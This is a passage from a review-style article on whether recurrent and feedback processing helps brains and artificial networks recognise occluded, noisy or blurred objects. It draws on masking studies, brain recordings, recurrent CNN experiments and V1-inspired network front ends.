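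Lu and colleagues then simulated each kind of development separately. The network chose shape 73% of the time with contrast sensitivity alone, but only 41% with acuity alone. Contrast sensitivity also contributed most to robustness, while acuity helped with some kinds of blur and hardly at all with noise. The blur-trained networks in the previous section did improve under noise, but most of their images stayed blurred throughout training. The researchers think the contrast threshold helps because it removes faint texture but keeps the strong, coarse waves that carry an object's overall structure.

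To test whether order mattered, Lu and colleagues shuffled the simulated ages so that the network received the same range of alterations in random order. After the first 20 simulated months, the network trained in the natural order relied more on shape than the one trained in random order. This is better evidence for an effect of order than the blur experiments provide. But the researchers reported this comparison only for shape and texture, so the network's robustness to noise and blur might come entirely from the altered images rather than their order.

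### From a working schedule to real children

A simulation like this can show that a schedule is enough to make a particular network more robust, but not that children become robust in the same way, especially since networks also improve when trained with constant blur or on hundreds of millions of web images.

The match with human behaviour also partly results from how Lu and colleagues chose their settings. They tried 48 combinations and selected versions of the network based on their preference for shape and their accuracy. One setting was how many months each round of training represents. The network began to prefer shape at a simulated age of about 20 months, and children do so by about age two, but a different number of months per round could have given a different age.

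Lu and colleagues say that the schedule does not faithfully copy what infants see. It leaves out eye movements, touch and changes in which objects a child encounters, and the network learns from labelled photographs. Versions they trained without labels showed a similar shift towards shape, so that effect probably doesn't require labels. Testing whether children depend on early blur would require comparing children who could all see patterns from birth but differed in early acuity, a comparison that cataract patients can't provide.

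## Masking, response timing and brain recordings

Experience may explain how people become good at recognising damaged images, but not how an adult brain recognises one when it appears. If the brain relies on lateral or feedback connections, these should take extra time. Object signals should then appear later for damaged images than for clear ones, and interrupting the brain's processing soon after an image appears should impair recognition more when the image is damaged. Researchers have tested both predictions, mostly with partly hidden objects and hardly at all with noise or blur.

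### How a backward mask could block feedback

Researchers usually interrupt visual processing with a backward mask, and the argument for using one depends on when signals reach each visual area. According to *The neural processes of illusory occlusion in object recognition* (Ramírez-Haro, Moerel and colleagues, 2026), the first signals reach V1 about 40 ms after the image appears. They reach the lateral occipital cortex, a human area that responds to objects much as IT does in monkeys, by about 100 ms. Feedback reaches V1 at about 80 to 100 ms.

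If a mask appears 50 ms after the start of the image, its signals reach V1 at about 90 ms. By then the first signals from the image have moved on to higher areas, but feedback about the image is just arriving in V1, where it meets activity caused by the mask. On this account, the mask spares the first feedforward sweep and disrupts the exchange between higher and lower areas.

Masks can also make clear images harder to recognise, so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence by itself. Researchers look for an interaction, in which masking lowers accuracy more for degraded images than for clear ones.

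### Masking objects with missing parts or low contrast

*The Limits of Feedforward Vision* (Wyatte, Curran and O'Reilly, 2012) looked for this interaction in 16 people. Participants saw each computer-drawn object in grey for 100 ms and chose among six categories: cannon, car, fish, gun, key and trumpet. In some trials, a mask made from jumbled pieces of the same pictures followed for 100 ms.

The researchers hid parts of each object by fading soft-edged circles of the picture into the grey background. Nothing appeared in front of the object, so this was closer to deleting parts than to covering them. They faded 29 circles per picture in the control condition and 73 in the heavily occluded one. In a low-contrast condition, they faded 29 circles and cut the picture's contrast to a quarter.

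The mask lowered accuracy in all three conditions, but by significantly more when the object had many missing parts or low contrast. Wyatte and colleagues explain this with a network in which a layer representing IT sends excitatory feedback to a layer representing V2 and V4. When an object has missing parts, the IT layer's first response is weak and fits several categories. Feedback strengthens the matching features in the V2/V4 layer, which then send a stronger signal back to the IT layer. After several rounds, the IT layer's activity closely resembles its response to the complete object.

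In one simulation, a mask shown after 20 processing steps stopped this recovery for an object that was 50% hidden, but came too late to affect one that was 20% hidden. With the feedback connections removed, the response to the 50% hidden object stayed weak however long the network ran.

The network closely reproduced the human results, but Wyatte and colleagues made the match easier by choosing the mask's timing to fit the human data and testing the network on pictures it had been trained on. They also argue that feedback must amplify signals. Some theories propose instead that feedback carries predictions for lower areas to subtract, but subtraction should leave a large error signal when an image matches memory poorly, and neurons respond less to occluded and faint objects.

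### Objects seen through small openings

Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2018), in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, combined masking with recordings from inside the human brain. They showed 325 objects from five categories (animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles) through small openings at random positions. Each picture stayed on the screen for 25 to 150 ms, followed by a grey screen or a noise mask.

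Without a mask, people were right 80% of the time when they could see about 35% of the object, and 59% of the time when they could see about 10%. Guessing would give 20%. The mask affected recognition of whole objects only at the shortest viewing times, but it severely reduced accuracy on partial objects whenever it appeared within 100 ms.

In a further experiment, people did better when the missing parts lay behind a visible black surface, in line with Johnson and Olshausen's findings, but a mask still impaired them. In another, people could categorise partly visible shapes of a kind they had never seen before, though a mask again impaired them. Practice with partial views of particular objects therefore can't fully explain their robustness.

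The recordings came from electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy, who saw 25 objects for 150 ms each, without a mask. Responses in the ventral stream peaked within 200 ms for whole objects and later for partial objects. The delay varied even between partial views of the same object, depending on which features the openings revealed.

Tang and colleagues then showed the same partial views to 33 other people, with masks at various delays. They plotted accuracy against mask delay for each picture and calculated a masking index:

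masking index = 1 − (area under the accuracy curve)

The index is the area, scaled to be 0 if the mask has no effect and 0.8 if it reduces people to guessing. One view of an object had an index of 0.03 and produced a brain response that peaked at 206 ms. Another view of the same object had an index of 0.20, and the response to it peaked at 248 ms.

Pictures that evoked later brain responses also showed larger masking effects, but only when they belonged to the category to which the electrode responded most strongly. For those pictures, the correlation was 0.37 after the researchers controlled for each picture's difficulty, so response time accounted for about 14% of the variation. A strong correlation was unlikely because each response time came from a single trial and the masking data came from different people. But the result depends on only two electrodes, which were chosen for their strong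 responses to particular categories.

The researchers also tested AlexNet and several deeper CNNs. They trained a simple classifier on each network's responses to whole objects and tested it on partial ones. AlexNet was less accurate than people whenever less than 40% of the object was visible, and the other networks led to the same conclusion.

To add recurrence, Tang and colleagues connected each of the 4,096 units in a late layer of AlexNet to all the others in that layer. The layer then updated itself repeatedly:

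h(t) = f(W · h(t − 1))

Here h(t) is the activity of the units at step *t*, W holds the strengths of the new connections, and f keeps each unit's activity within fixed limits. The researchers set W with a method from Hopfield networks, an early kind of memory model, so that the pattern for each whole object was an attractor, a state that the network moves towards from similar states and then stays in. A partial object starts the layer in a distorted state, and the updates move it towards the pattern for a whole object.

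This raised accuracy on partial objects to 57%, significantly higher than with the original layer. With more updates, the objects that were easy or hard for the model also increasingly matched those that were easy or hard for people. Accuracy was 37% when the researchers replaced the object with a mask after two updates, and 58% when they did so after 256 updates.

The comparison gave the recurrent model an advantage because its connections stored the whole objects. This advantage alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, since fine-tuning AlexNet on the same 325 whole objects did not help it at low visibility. Tang and colleagues call the model a proof of concept and say that other feedforward networks might also succeed.

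### When signals from occluded objects appear

*Beyond core object recognition*, by Rajaei and colleagues, used real occluders and whole-head magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond. Fifteen people saw pictures of a camel, deer, car or motorcycle for 34 ms each. Black circles covered 0%, 60% or 80% of the object. The 0% pictures also contained circles, placed off the object, so the presence of circles alone could not explain a difference in timing.

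For each millisecond, the researchers trained a classifier to tell from the MEG signals which of two objects a person had seen. Accuracy above chance means the signals at that moment contain information about the object.

| Time after the object appeared | Nothing hidden | 60% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Object information first detectable | 79 ms | 123 ms |
| Object information at its peak | 139 ms | 199 ms |

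With 80% of the object hidden, the classifier never did reliably better than chance, although people still did.

In half the trials, a changing mask began 51 ms after the object appeared. For fully visible objects, the mask had no significant effect, either in the MEG signals or on people's accuracy in a separate test. When 60% of the object was hidden, the mask reduced people's accuracy, and the classifier no longer did reliably better than chance. The mask's effect was largest from 185 to 237 ms, around the time when information about unmasked occluded objects peaked.

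Rajaei and colleagues also trained classifiers on brain recordings from one moment and tested them on recordings from others. For fully visible objects, until the peak at about 140 ms, classifiers worked only close to their training time, as if the signal passed quickly from one stage to the next. For occluded objects, classifiers trained around 200 ms worked over a much wider range. The researchers take this as a sign of loops within or between nearby areas, because feedback from the front of the brain usually becomes prominent only after 200 ms. Feedforward neurons that keep responding for a long time could produce a similar pattern.

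The network comparison by Rajaei and colleagues is weaker evidence about recurrence than it first appears, because their "recurrent" network was ResNet-152, a feedforward CNN, with its layers regrouped and described as repeated steps. This network matched people on both fully visible and occluded objects, while AlexNet matched them only on fully visible ones. It also resembled the MEG signals from occluded objects better than AlexNet did after 150 ms, but not before. Reading out the answer after more steps improved its accuracy, which reached the human level after 13 steps at 60% occlusion and after 43 steps at 80%. Rajaei and colleagues think the important difference from AlexNet was the number of processing steps, whether a network gets them from loops or from extra layers.

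### Monkeys and images that networks find hard

Researchers can record from many IT neurons in monkeys. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution*, Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) selected "challenge" images that primates recognised but feedforward CNNs did not. They did not select the images for a set amount of noise, blur or occlusion, so the results concern difficult images in general.

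Enough information to identify the object appeared in IT about 30 ms later for challenge images than for control images. Primates recognised both sets equally well, so the challenge images weren't simply harder for them. The top layers of CNNs explained about half of the variation in IT responses at the start of the response, but less than 20% between 150 and 200 ms, when many of the challenge images became identifiable.

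To look for the source of the late signals, Kar and DiCarlo (2021) used a drug to inactivate part of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. In a later conference abstract, Kar and coauthors report that this kind of inactivation made monkeys recognise objects less accurately and reduced the information about the objects in IT activity. Both effects were larger for images whose objects take longer to become identifiable from IT activity.

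This evidence is more direct than a delay or a masking effect, because the experimenters changed activity in one area and saw the effect in another. If the prefrontal area only received results from IT, inactivating it should have harmed the monkeys' choices but left IT unaffected. The area may instead normally give IT general support, such as attention, without sending back information about the particular image. Kar and coauthors treat its exact role as an open question.

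These images were again chosen by when IT solved them, not for a particular kind of damage. Some related evidence comes from occlusion. The review *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion* reports that signals from the same prefrontal area influence how selectively V4 neurons respond to shapes. The finding comes from an experiment in *Dynamic representation of partially occluded objects in primate prefrontal and visual cortex*, which studied monkeys viewing partly covered objects.

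### Objects behind an illusory shape

If feedback helps people both to fill in hidden objects and to see the things that hide them, the two processes might help or hinder each other. Ramírez-Haro and colleagues tested this with Kanizsa figures, which are made of disks with a wedge cut out, like Pac-Man. When the wedges line up as the corners of a triangle or square, people see the whole shape even though its sides aren't drawn, and turning the disks makes it disappear. Earlier research suggests that seeing these illusory edges depends on feedback to V1.

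The researchers cropped pictures of 30 kinds of object so that the missing part seemed to lie behind the illusory shape. Turning the disks removed the illusory shape without changing the visible part of the object. The shape should improve recognition if it acts like a real occluder, and worsen it if seeing the shape and completing the object compete for the same feedback.

Lining up the disks made no detectable difference to accuracy or speed in two online experiments. In one, 112 people judged whether an object was biological, and in the other, 55 people judged whether it matched a word. This is only weak evidence that the illusion has no effect, because the results were between 1.9 and 2.6 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one, and researchers often require a ratio of at least three.

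The word-matching experiment deserves particular caution. Ramírez-Haro and colleagues report an average accuracy of 50%, which is chance level, but also say that they excluded everyone below 60% and kept 55 of the 61 participants. These figures can't both be right if they describe the same trials, because 55 people scoring at least 60% would bring the average for all 61 to at least 54%.

The researchers also recorded electrical signals from the scalp (EEG) while another 29 people viewed the pictures. Using these signals, they could distinguish between objects from about 100 ms after a picture appeared, but could tell whether an illusory shape was present only from about 150 ms. Objects were briefly easier to distinguish when there was no illusory shape, as one would expect if processing the object competes with processing the illusory shape, but the researchers considered these differences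 too short-lived to count.

Ramírez-Haro and colleagues conclude that the brain may process the object and the illusory shape independently. They also suggest that the objects may have been so easy to recognise that people did not need to fill in the missing parts. In that case, the experiment provides little evidence about whether feedback helps with heavier occlusion. They propose showing the illusory shape 100 ms before the object, so that the apparent occluder is in place when completion begins.

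### Could a feedforward system be just as slow?

Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) report in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* that earlier studies found delays of 50 to 100 ms for occluded objects. They say the delays and masking effects strongly suggest longer processing, but do not prove that it is recurrent. The simplest alternative is that an occluded object gives the brain weaker evidence, which takes longer to build up.

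A small calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that a feedforward signal begins at time t₀ and rises towards a maximum strength A, with a time constant τ that sets how quickly it rises. If a classifier can detect the object once the signal reaches a level θ, the detection time is

t = t₀ + τ · ln(A / (A − θ))

With the invented values t₀ = 60 ms, τ = 50 ms and θ = 1, a clear object with a maximum strength of 3 becomes detectable at 80 ms, and an occluded object with a maximum strength of 1.4 at 123 ms. These times almost match those Rajaei and colleagues measured, even though both signals begin at 60 ms and involve no feedback.

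A weaker signal alone can't explain why the peak also moved from 139 to 199 ms, because weakening a signal doesn't change when it peaks. Rajaei and colleagues also tested this explanation by training classifiers on activity from fully visible objects and testing them on activity from occluded ones, and vice versa. If occlusion only weakened the signal, classifiers trained on the strong signals should have transferred better than those trained on the weak ones, but the researchers found no such difference. Activity from occluded objects tended to match earlier activity from visible objects. About two-thirds of the successful matches were shifted in this direction, compared with the half expected if there were no delay.

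The signals therefore seem to have been late as well as faint, but a feedforward system could also produce this delay. A neuron that adds up its input until it reaches a threshold fires later when the input is weak, and these delays add up from one area to the next. If weak input added 15 ms in each of V1, V2, V4 and IT, the signal would leave IT 60 ms late.

Two further findings fit both explanations, recurrent processing and the gradual build-up of evidence. Tang and colleagues found that brain responses came later for partial objects whose representation in AlexNet was further from the average for whole objects of that category (a correlation of about 0.3). A more distorted representation would take more recurrent steps to repair, but it would also provide weaker evidence. *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* reports that category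 information reached high-level cortex later when people saw each picture for less time. The paper attributes this delay to recurrence, but a shorter view also provides less evidence to build up.

Other findings are harder to explain without feedback. *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion* describes recordings in which V2 neurons responded to occluded objects 30 ms before V1 neurons did. A signal that only travels up the visual system should reach V1 first. Weak evidence alone also doesn't easily explain the delay for Kar and colleagues' challenge images, since primates recognised the control images no better. Equal accuracy doesn't rule out a slower build-up of evidence, however, because animals might reach the same accuracy by using evidence that arrives later. The prefrontal inactivation experiments avoid this problem because they don't rely on timing to show that one area influences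 another.

### Does a mask interrupt only feedback?

Masking has several possible explanations. In one feedforward account, the mask's signal travels through a faster channel than the image's signal, catches up with it and suppresses it. Wyatte and colleagues consider this unlikely because there is little evidence for such suppression between channels. In another account, neurons responding to the mask inhibit neighbouring neurons that are still responding to the image. This would disrupt lateral connections within an area, not feedback from higher areas.

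A mask could also add noise, because neurons still gathering evidence about the object would start mixing in signals from the mask. Wyatte and colleagues themselves suggest something similar to explain why masking reduces the information in IT responses. Extra time could help even a feedforward network if its neurons are noisy, since they can become more reliable by averaging their input over time. Wyatte and colleagues argue that such a network shouldn't benefit because no new information arrives after the first sweep, but this reasoning fits their simulated network without feedback better than it fits noisy neurons.

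Adding noise could even produce the expected interaction. Suppose a mask lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 1 for every object. Accuracy would fall from 98% to about 95% on a clear object, and from 75% to about 52% on a damaged one. The mask would have the same effect on both in log-odds, but accuracy would drop far more on the damaged object because accuracy on the clear one was already close to its limit. Wyatte and colleagues point out that people were not at the limit in their control condition, since the mask reduced accuracy there too. The problem remains, however, because a given change in log-odds starts to produce smaller changes in accuracy well below 100%.

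Timing could explain why Rajaei and colleagues' mask did not disturb the MEG signals from fully visible objects, a result they use to argue against a feedforward explanation. The mask began 51 ms after the object. If its signals took 79 ms to become detectable, as those from a visible object did, they would appear at about 130 ms. By then, information about a visible object was close to its peak, which came at 139 ms, but information about an occluded object did not peak until 199 ms. The mask would therefore disrupt the signals from an occluded object more, whether the brain was using feedback or still adding up feedforward signals.

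The masking and timing results are therefore not fully independent. Both show that the brain needs more time to process occluded objects, but neither identifies which connections it uses during that time. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* adds that feedforward and recurrent activity overlap in time and place soon after the first sweep, so no mask delay can separate them cleanly. It also cites evidence that recurrence helps the brain recognise objects in plain view, so responses to those objects are not a purely feedforward baseline.

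Recognizing objects under noise and blur may also take extra time. In the experiment by Subramanian and colleagues, people's accuracy improved at every level of noise and blur when they had longer to respond. But slow evidence gathering would produce the same result. The recordings under occlusion can't show whether noise or blur requires feedback, because a visual system might use feedback to account for a visible occluder but reduce pixel noise by averaging within the first sweep. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* mentions that masks make it harder to detect an animal when the animal is farther away in the picture, even without damage or occlusion. Masking effects therefore seem to accompany difficulty in general.

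### Why 200 milliseconds is a weak limit on feedback

Geirhos and colleagues showed people noisy and blurred images for only 200 ms each, followed by a mask, and people still recognised them better than early CNNs did. This might suggest that people need only the first feedforward sweep, and that the networks' weakness therefore lies in their training or their filters.

The 200 ms viewing time was too long to rule out heavy use of feedback. A mask that appears at 200 ms doesn't reach V1 until about 240 ms, well over 100 ms after the first signals reach object areas, and feedback to the area immediately below can take as little as 10 ms. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, masks that appeared within 100 ms clearly disrupted recognition of partial objects. But the 200 ms result doesn't show that people used feedback, because feedforward networks trained on more images later matched or beat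 people on noise under the same viewing conditions.

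## Networks built with recurrence, feedback or a model of early visual cortex

Researchers can't switch off all the feedback in a person's visual system, but they can add feedback connections to an artificial network, retrain it and test whether it becomes more robust. An improvement suggests that the connections help, at least in that network. But adding a component usually brings other changes, such as extra weights, more processing steps or random noise during training, and any of these could be the cause.

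### Lateral and top-down connections in small networks

Spoerer, McClure and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared four small networks with two convolutional layers each. One had only bottom-up connections. The others also had lateral connections, top-down connections or both. In the network with both, a unit's total input at time step *t* is

z(t) = B(t) + L(t − 1) + T(t − 1) + b

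Here B comes from the layer below, L from the unit's own layer, T from the layer above, and b is a constant. The recurrent networks processed each image for four steps with the same weights at every step.

Recurrent connections add weights, so the researchers also built two larger feedforward networks as controls. One had twice as many filters per layer, and the other had 5 × 5 filters instead of 3 × 3. The control with more filters had slightly more weights than the largest recurrent network.

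In one task, the networks named a digit covered with fragments of other digits. In another, they named several overlapping digits. A third used handwritten digits with Gaussian noise. The table gives error rates for the hardest version of each task.

| Error rate | 50 fragments | Five overlapping digits | Strongest noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 75.6% | 19.6% | 39.0% |
| Feedforward, more filters | 68.5% | 16.5% | 35.2% |
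| Feedforward, larger filters | 29.6% | 14.0% | 17.4% |
| Top-down connections | 17.0% | 15.8% | 8.7% |
| Lateral connections | 11.1% | 12.3% | 11.5% |
| Both | 9.3% | 11.5% | 8.9% |

The recurrent networks did best with fragments and noise. With overlapping digits, the feedforward network with larger filters beat the one with top-down connections.

Spoerer and colleagues had not expected recurrence to help with Gaussian noise, because the best linear filter for a simple feature such as an edge stays the best when independent noise is added, leaving little for recurrence to improve. But top-down connections helped more than lateral ones at the strongest noise level.

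Some of the advantage probably comes from how much of the image each unit can use. In the basic feedforward network, a second-layer unit receives signals from an area 8 pixels wide in a 32-pixel-wide image. The larger filters widen this area to 14 pixels, and lateral connections widen it to 20 pixels by the fourth step. Spoerer and colleagues suggest that the wider area explains why the larger filters helped so much. Extra feedforward layers would also widen the area and add processing steps, but none of their feedforward networks had more than two convolutional layers.

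### Computational depth

In their 2026 paper on explaining away, Kang and colleagues compared 23 network architectures. They trained the networks on pictures of two overlapping items of clothing, drawn from four categories: T-shirt, pullover, bag and ankle boot. The front item hid 50% to 75% of the other, and the main task was to name both. To avoid favouring any design, they searched for the best training settings for each one separately. Most of the recurrent networks named the front item one step before the partly hidden one, while the standard feedforward networks named both at once.

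Recurrent networks were more accurate than feedforward networks with the same number of layers. Running them for more steps improved their accuracy without adding weights. But a feedforward network with twelve convolutional layers was more accurate than most of the recurrent networks and nearly as accurate as the best one, which ran for ten steps.

The researchers explain this with a measure they call computational depth. It is the largest number of times that a signal passes through a set of weights and a nonlinearity on its way from input to output. In a feedforward network, this is the number of layers. In an ordinary recurrent network,

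computational depth = number of layers + number of recurrent iterations

A network with five layers and nine recurrent iterations has a computational depth of 14, the same as a feedforward network with 14 layers. Accuracy rose with computational depth and levelled off above about eight. The number of weights predicted accuracy much less well.

Recurrent networks also reuse the same weights at every step. To test whether this matters, Kang and colleagues forced some layers of the deep feedforward network to share weights. Accuracy fell slightly, so repeating the same operation gave no advantage in itself.

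Recurrence was still useful in practice, because recurrent networks were far more accurate than feedforward networks with the same number of weights.

Kang and colleagues think earlier studies found a larger advantage for recurrence because their comparisons were uneven. Some studies used feedforward networks that had not been trained on occluded images, and others compared very different architectures or only shallow ones.

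The study provides less evidence about top-down connections. Many of the patterns the researchers tried were hard to train and performed poorly, so the researchers reported only the four that were competitive with the other recurrent networks. The poor performance may reflect the limits of current training methods rather than the value of top-down connections in a brain.

### Testing whether networks explain away the occluder

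When a boot covers part of a pullover, the boot's edge can look like part of the pullover's outline, and a sleeve may be missing. A network that has recognised the boot could assign the edge to the boot and treat the sleeve as hidden rather than absent.

Kang and colleagues tested for explaining away by comparing networks trained to name both items with networks trained to name only the hidden one. Almost all the recurrent networks that named the front item before the hidden one became better at recognising the hidden item. Networks that named both items at once, including the feedforward ones, became slightly worse at it.

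Naming the hidden item first didn't help networks recognise the front item, which is fully visible and has no occluder to explain away. If the extra labels had simply improved training, this order should have helped too.

In a further test, the network had to name the hidden item before the front one, but at the same computational depth as in the original order. Networks that named the front item first were still better at recognising the hidden one.

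They then took a trained network and, after its first step, replaced its hidden state, the activity it carries over to the next step, with that of an identical copy that had seen a different picture. Both pictures contained the same hidden item, but the front items differed in category, angle or both. The swap made the network worse at recognising the hidden item, most of all when they replaced the state of the early layers. A corresponding swap had little effect on how well the network recognised the front item.

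This is good evidence that the network uses what it carries over from the first step, but it doesn't show that the useful part is information about the front item. A front item with a different shape leaves different parts of the hidden item visible, even if it covers the same share. The replacement state may therefore have given the network wrong information about both items.

The clothing pictures were small, grey and flat, so Kang and colleagues repeated the reversed-order test with about 164,000 rendered colour images of three-dimensional objects in rooms. The front object hid 30% to 50% of the other. They used CORnet-R, a network whose four blocks stand for V1, V2, V4 and IT. It was pretrained on ImageNet, and they fine-tuned it on the new images. Naming the front object first again improved recognition of the partly hidden one, but the advantage shrank as the network ran for more steps.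 CORnet-R has recurrent connections only within each block, so the effect doesn't require feedback from higher areas to lower ones.

Naming the front item first also helps networks without recurrence. Feedforward networks that named the front item at an intermediate layer and the hidden item at a later one recognised the hidden item better than versions that named the hidden item first. This was true of all three designs tested, with computational depth again held equal. Later layers can evidently use information about the occluder just as later time steps can.

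In all these experiments, training imposed the order in which the networks named the objects. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit depends on this order, so the results don't show that a recurrent network will explain away an occluder whenever one is present. They also mention that the benefit may come more generally from doing an easier task before a harder one. Testing the networks on two objects that don't overlap, one harder to recognise than the other, would help to separate the two explanations.

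### Rebuilding the hidden object

A network can use information about an occluder without filling in what lies behind it. To test whether a network could fill in the hidden part, Kang and colleagues built a separate model, Recon-Net. It is loosely based on recordings that suggest the prefrontal cortex sends V4 a corrected signal when an object is partly covered.

Recon-Net receives the occluded picture and a picture of the front item alone. It predicts a compact description of the hidden item, and an image generator turns this into a picture of the whole item. The model revises its description using the generated picture and the two input pictures, and repeats this over five steps. In some cases, its first category was wrong but a later one was correct.

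A classifier trained only on whole items lost about 20% accuracy on occluded ones. When it received Recon-Net's reconstructions of those items instead, it did almost as well as a classifier trained on occluded pictures.

Recon-Net's task was much easier than a brain's. Its generator was trained to generate only four kinds of clothing, and the model did far worse when the hidden item was rotated or shifted, unless additional networks first computed how to undo the change. Naming an occluded object is evidently easier than reconstructing it.

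### Do people use information about the occluder?

Researchers can't easily stop people from identifying the front object, so Kang and colleagues instead helped them identify it early. In an online experiment, each participant saw a single object for 500 ms and, after a gap of 25 or 50 ms, two overlapping objects for 400 ms. The front object covered 70% to 90% of the other. Participants then chose which of two pictures showed the hidden object, so guessing would be right half the time.

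The single object was either the one that would appear in front or a random object, depending on the trial. Seeing the occluder first raised accuracy from 72.5% to 76.5% and cut the average response time from 0.974 to 0.935 seconds. Accuracy was higher at all three levels of occlusion.

The analysis includes only 41 of the 182 people who began the task. The researchers excluded participants who failed too many attention checks, responded too quickly or scored below 55%. These rules don't obviously favour either kind of trial, since each participant did both, but the people who remained may not be typical.

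Ordinary priming, in which seeing an object makes people recognise it more easily or become more likely to report it, doesn't readily explain the result. The researchers point out that priming should speed up recognition of the front object and might even lead people to choose it by mistake.

Two other explanations remain possible. Every trial showed something first, so the random object may have distracted people rather than the occluder helping them. Neurons also tend to respond less to something they have just responded to. A weaker response to the repeated occluder could make the hidden object stand out, without any feedback about what the occluder was.

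### Feedback in noisy images

Noise contains no separate object for a network to identify and discount, so feedback would have to help in another way. *Deep Feedback Models* (Calhas and Oliveira, 2025) tested a network that feeds a high-level signal back to its input and processes it together with the image. The network repeats this for five steps, and each update has less weight than the last, which keeps the activity from growing out of control.

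They compared a ResNet-18 with and without this feedback on ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The training images had noise too.

| Accuracy | No noise | Strongest noise | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 41.8% | 27.8% | 14.0 |
| Feedforward | 36.3% | 26.0% | 10.3 |

The feedback network was more accurate than the feedforward network at every noise level, which Calhas and Oliveira take as a sign of greater robustness. But noise cut its lead from 5.5 percentage points to 1.8. The feedback network lost more accuracy both in points and as a share of its clean score (34% compared with 28%). Feedback improved object recognition in general but did not reduce the decline under noise.

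Calhas and Oliveira say the gap narrows because strong noise pushes every model towards guessing. That can't be the whole explanation, since both networks were still right more than a quarter of the time, and guessing among a thousand categories would be right only 0.1% of the time.

They also trained larger networks on clean medical images and tested them on damaged ones. For photographs of the retina, the scores ran on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With Gaussian noise, the feedback network scored 0.691 and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.701. With defocus blur, the feedback network scored 0.714 and the ResNet-50 scored 0.704. A version of the feedback network that ran for the same number of steps with its feedback signal set to zero scored 0.712 on blur, so most of that small gain came from the repeated processing. All these differences are smaller than the typical variation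 between training runs on undamaged retinal images.

Feedback helped more when training data were scarce. With 512 ImageNet pictures per category, the feedback version of ResNet-50 reached 64.4% accuracy and the ordinary version 59.0%. With the full set of about 1,280 per category, both exceeded 72%. This fits the suggestion that recurrence could help a brain learn from less experience. However, these networks were tested on clean images.

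Feedback can also make noise worse. In *Information in a recurrent Retina-V1 network with realistic noise, feedback and nonlinearities*, Rodríguez, Giménez and Malo (2026) simulated signals passing from the retina through the lateral geniculate nucleus to V1, with random noise at each stage and feedback from V1. They tried to reconstruct the original image from the V1 signal. A moderate amount of feedback gave a better reconstruction than none, but too much made the error grow explosively.

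In a simple feedback loop, a unit adds a fraction *g* of its own output to its input, and its activity settles at 1 / (1 − *g*) times the original input. The activity is twice the input when *g* is 0.5 and ten times the input when *g* is 0.9, but it never settles when *g* is 1. The loop amplifies any noise already in the input along with the signal, though it can still help the signal stand out from noise that enters at a later stage. Rodríguez and colleagues studied noise inside the visual system and did not test object recognition, so their results don't show that feedback would help with a noisy photograph.

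Top-down connections may also have purposes that none of these tests measure. van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out that attention and expectations depend on signals from outside the visual cortex, which can influence visual processing only through feedback. Someone looking for a cyclist on a foggy road can use both, but a network that classifies unrelated photographs has no goal or context to use.

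### Front ends that imitate V1

In 2020, Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced VOneNet, a feedforward network that replaces the first stage of a standard CNN with a fixed model of the primary visual cortex (V1). The rest of the network learns as usual. In *Combining Different V1 Brain Model Variants to Improve Robustness to Image Corruptions*, Baidya, Dapello and colleagues (2021) describe this design and test which parts of it matter.

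The V1 model begins with Gabor filters, which are small patches of stripes that fade towards the edges. A filter with vertical stripes has the weights

G(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πfx)

where σ sets its size and *f* the spacing of its stripes. Rotating it gives filters for other angles. The model draws its angles, sizes and frequencies from the ranges that biologists have measured in V1 neurons.

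Half of the model's 512 channels then imitate V1's simple cells, and the other half imitate its complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. A model can get this tolerance by computing √(*a*² + *b*²), where *a* and *b* are the outputs of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart.

Finally, the model adds random noise, because a real neuron's response to the same image varies slightly between viewings. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains that the noise is scaled to match V1 activity over 25 ms. Its variance equals the average response, so weak responses are much noisier relative to their size. An average response of 100 has a standard deviation of 10, while an average response of 4 has a standard deviation of 2.

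Baidya and colleagues attached several versions of this front end to a ResNet-18 and trained them on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 categories. They tested the networks on the 15 types of damage in Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark. The table shows their average result for each group of damage types.

| Accuracy | Clean | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
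| ResNet-18 alone | 58.9% | 21.6% | 17.9% | 25.5% | 27.2% |
| Full V1 model | 52.3% | 29.3% | 19.5% | 24.0% | 26.6% |
| V1 model without neural noise | 56.0% | 24.2% | 18.2% | 26.7% | 27.5% |
| Coarse filters only | 39.0% | 31.3% | 33.5% | 19.0% | 26.6% |
| Medium filters only | 49.3% | 31.4% | 31.4% | 25.7% | 32.0% |

The full V1 model helped most with noisy images, raising accuracy by 7.7 points. Without its neural noise, the gain was only 2.6 points. About two-thirds of the benefit therefore depended on random noise inside the network during training, which may work much like adding noise to the training photographs.

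The same neural noise lowered accuracy on images with some other kinds of damage. With the full model, accuracy fell from 22.8% to 17.7% in fog and from 10.5% to 6.2% at low contrast. Removing the neural noise eliminated most of this loss. Fog and low contrast weaken the filters' responses, and this kind of noise distorts weak responses most.

Using only coarse filters nearly doubled accuracy on blurred images but lowered it by 20 points on clean ones, as expected if blur harms a network by removing fine detail it relies on. The filters were selected only by frequency, so the trade-off doesn't depend on imitating every property of V1. Simple cells also worked better than complex cells on every type of damage, which is surprising if tolerance to small shifts is supposed to make vision robust.

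Averaging the outputs of eight networks with different V1 models avoided most of these trade-offs. The combined network was as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-18 on clean images and 38% more accurate, in relative terms, on damaged ones. Combining eight copies of the standard V1 network helped less, so varying the V1 models was useful. However, Baidya and colleagues say that the method is hardly plausible as a model of the brain.

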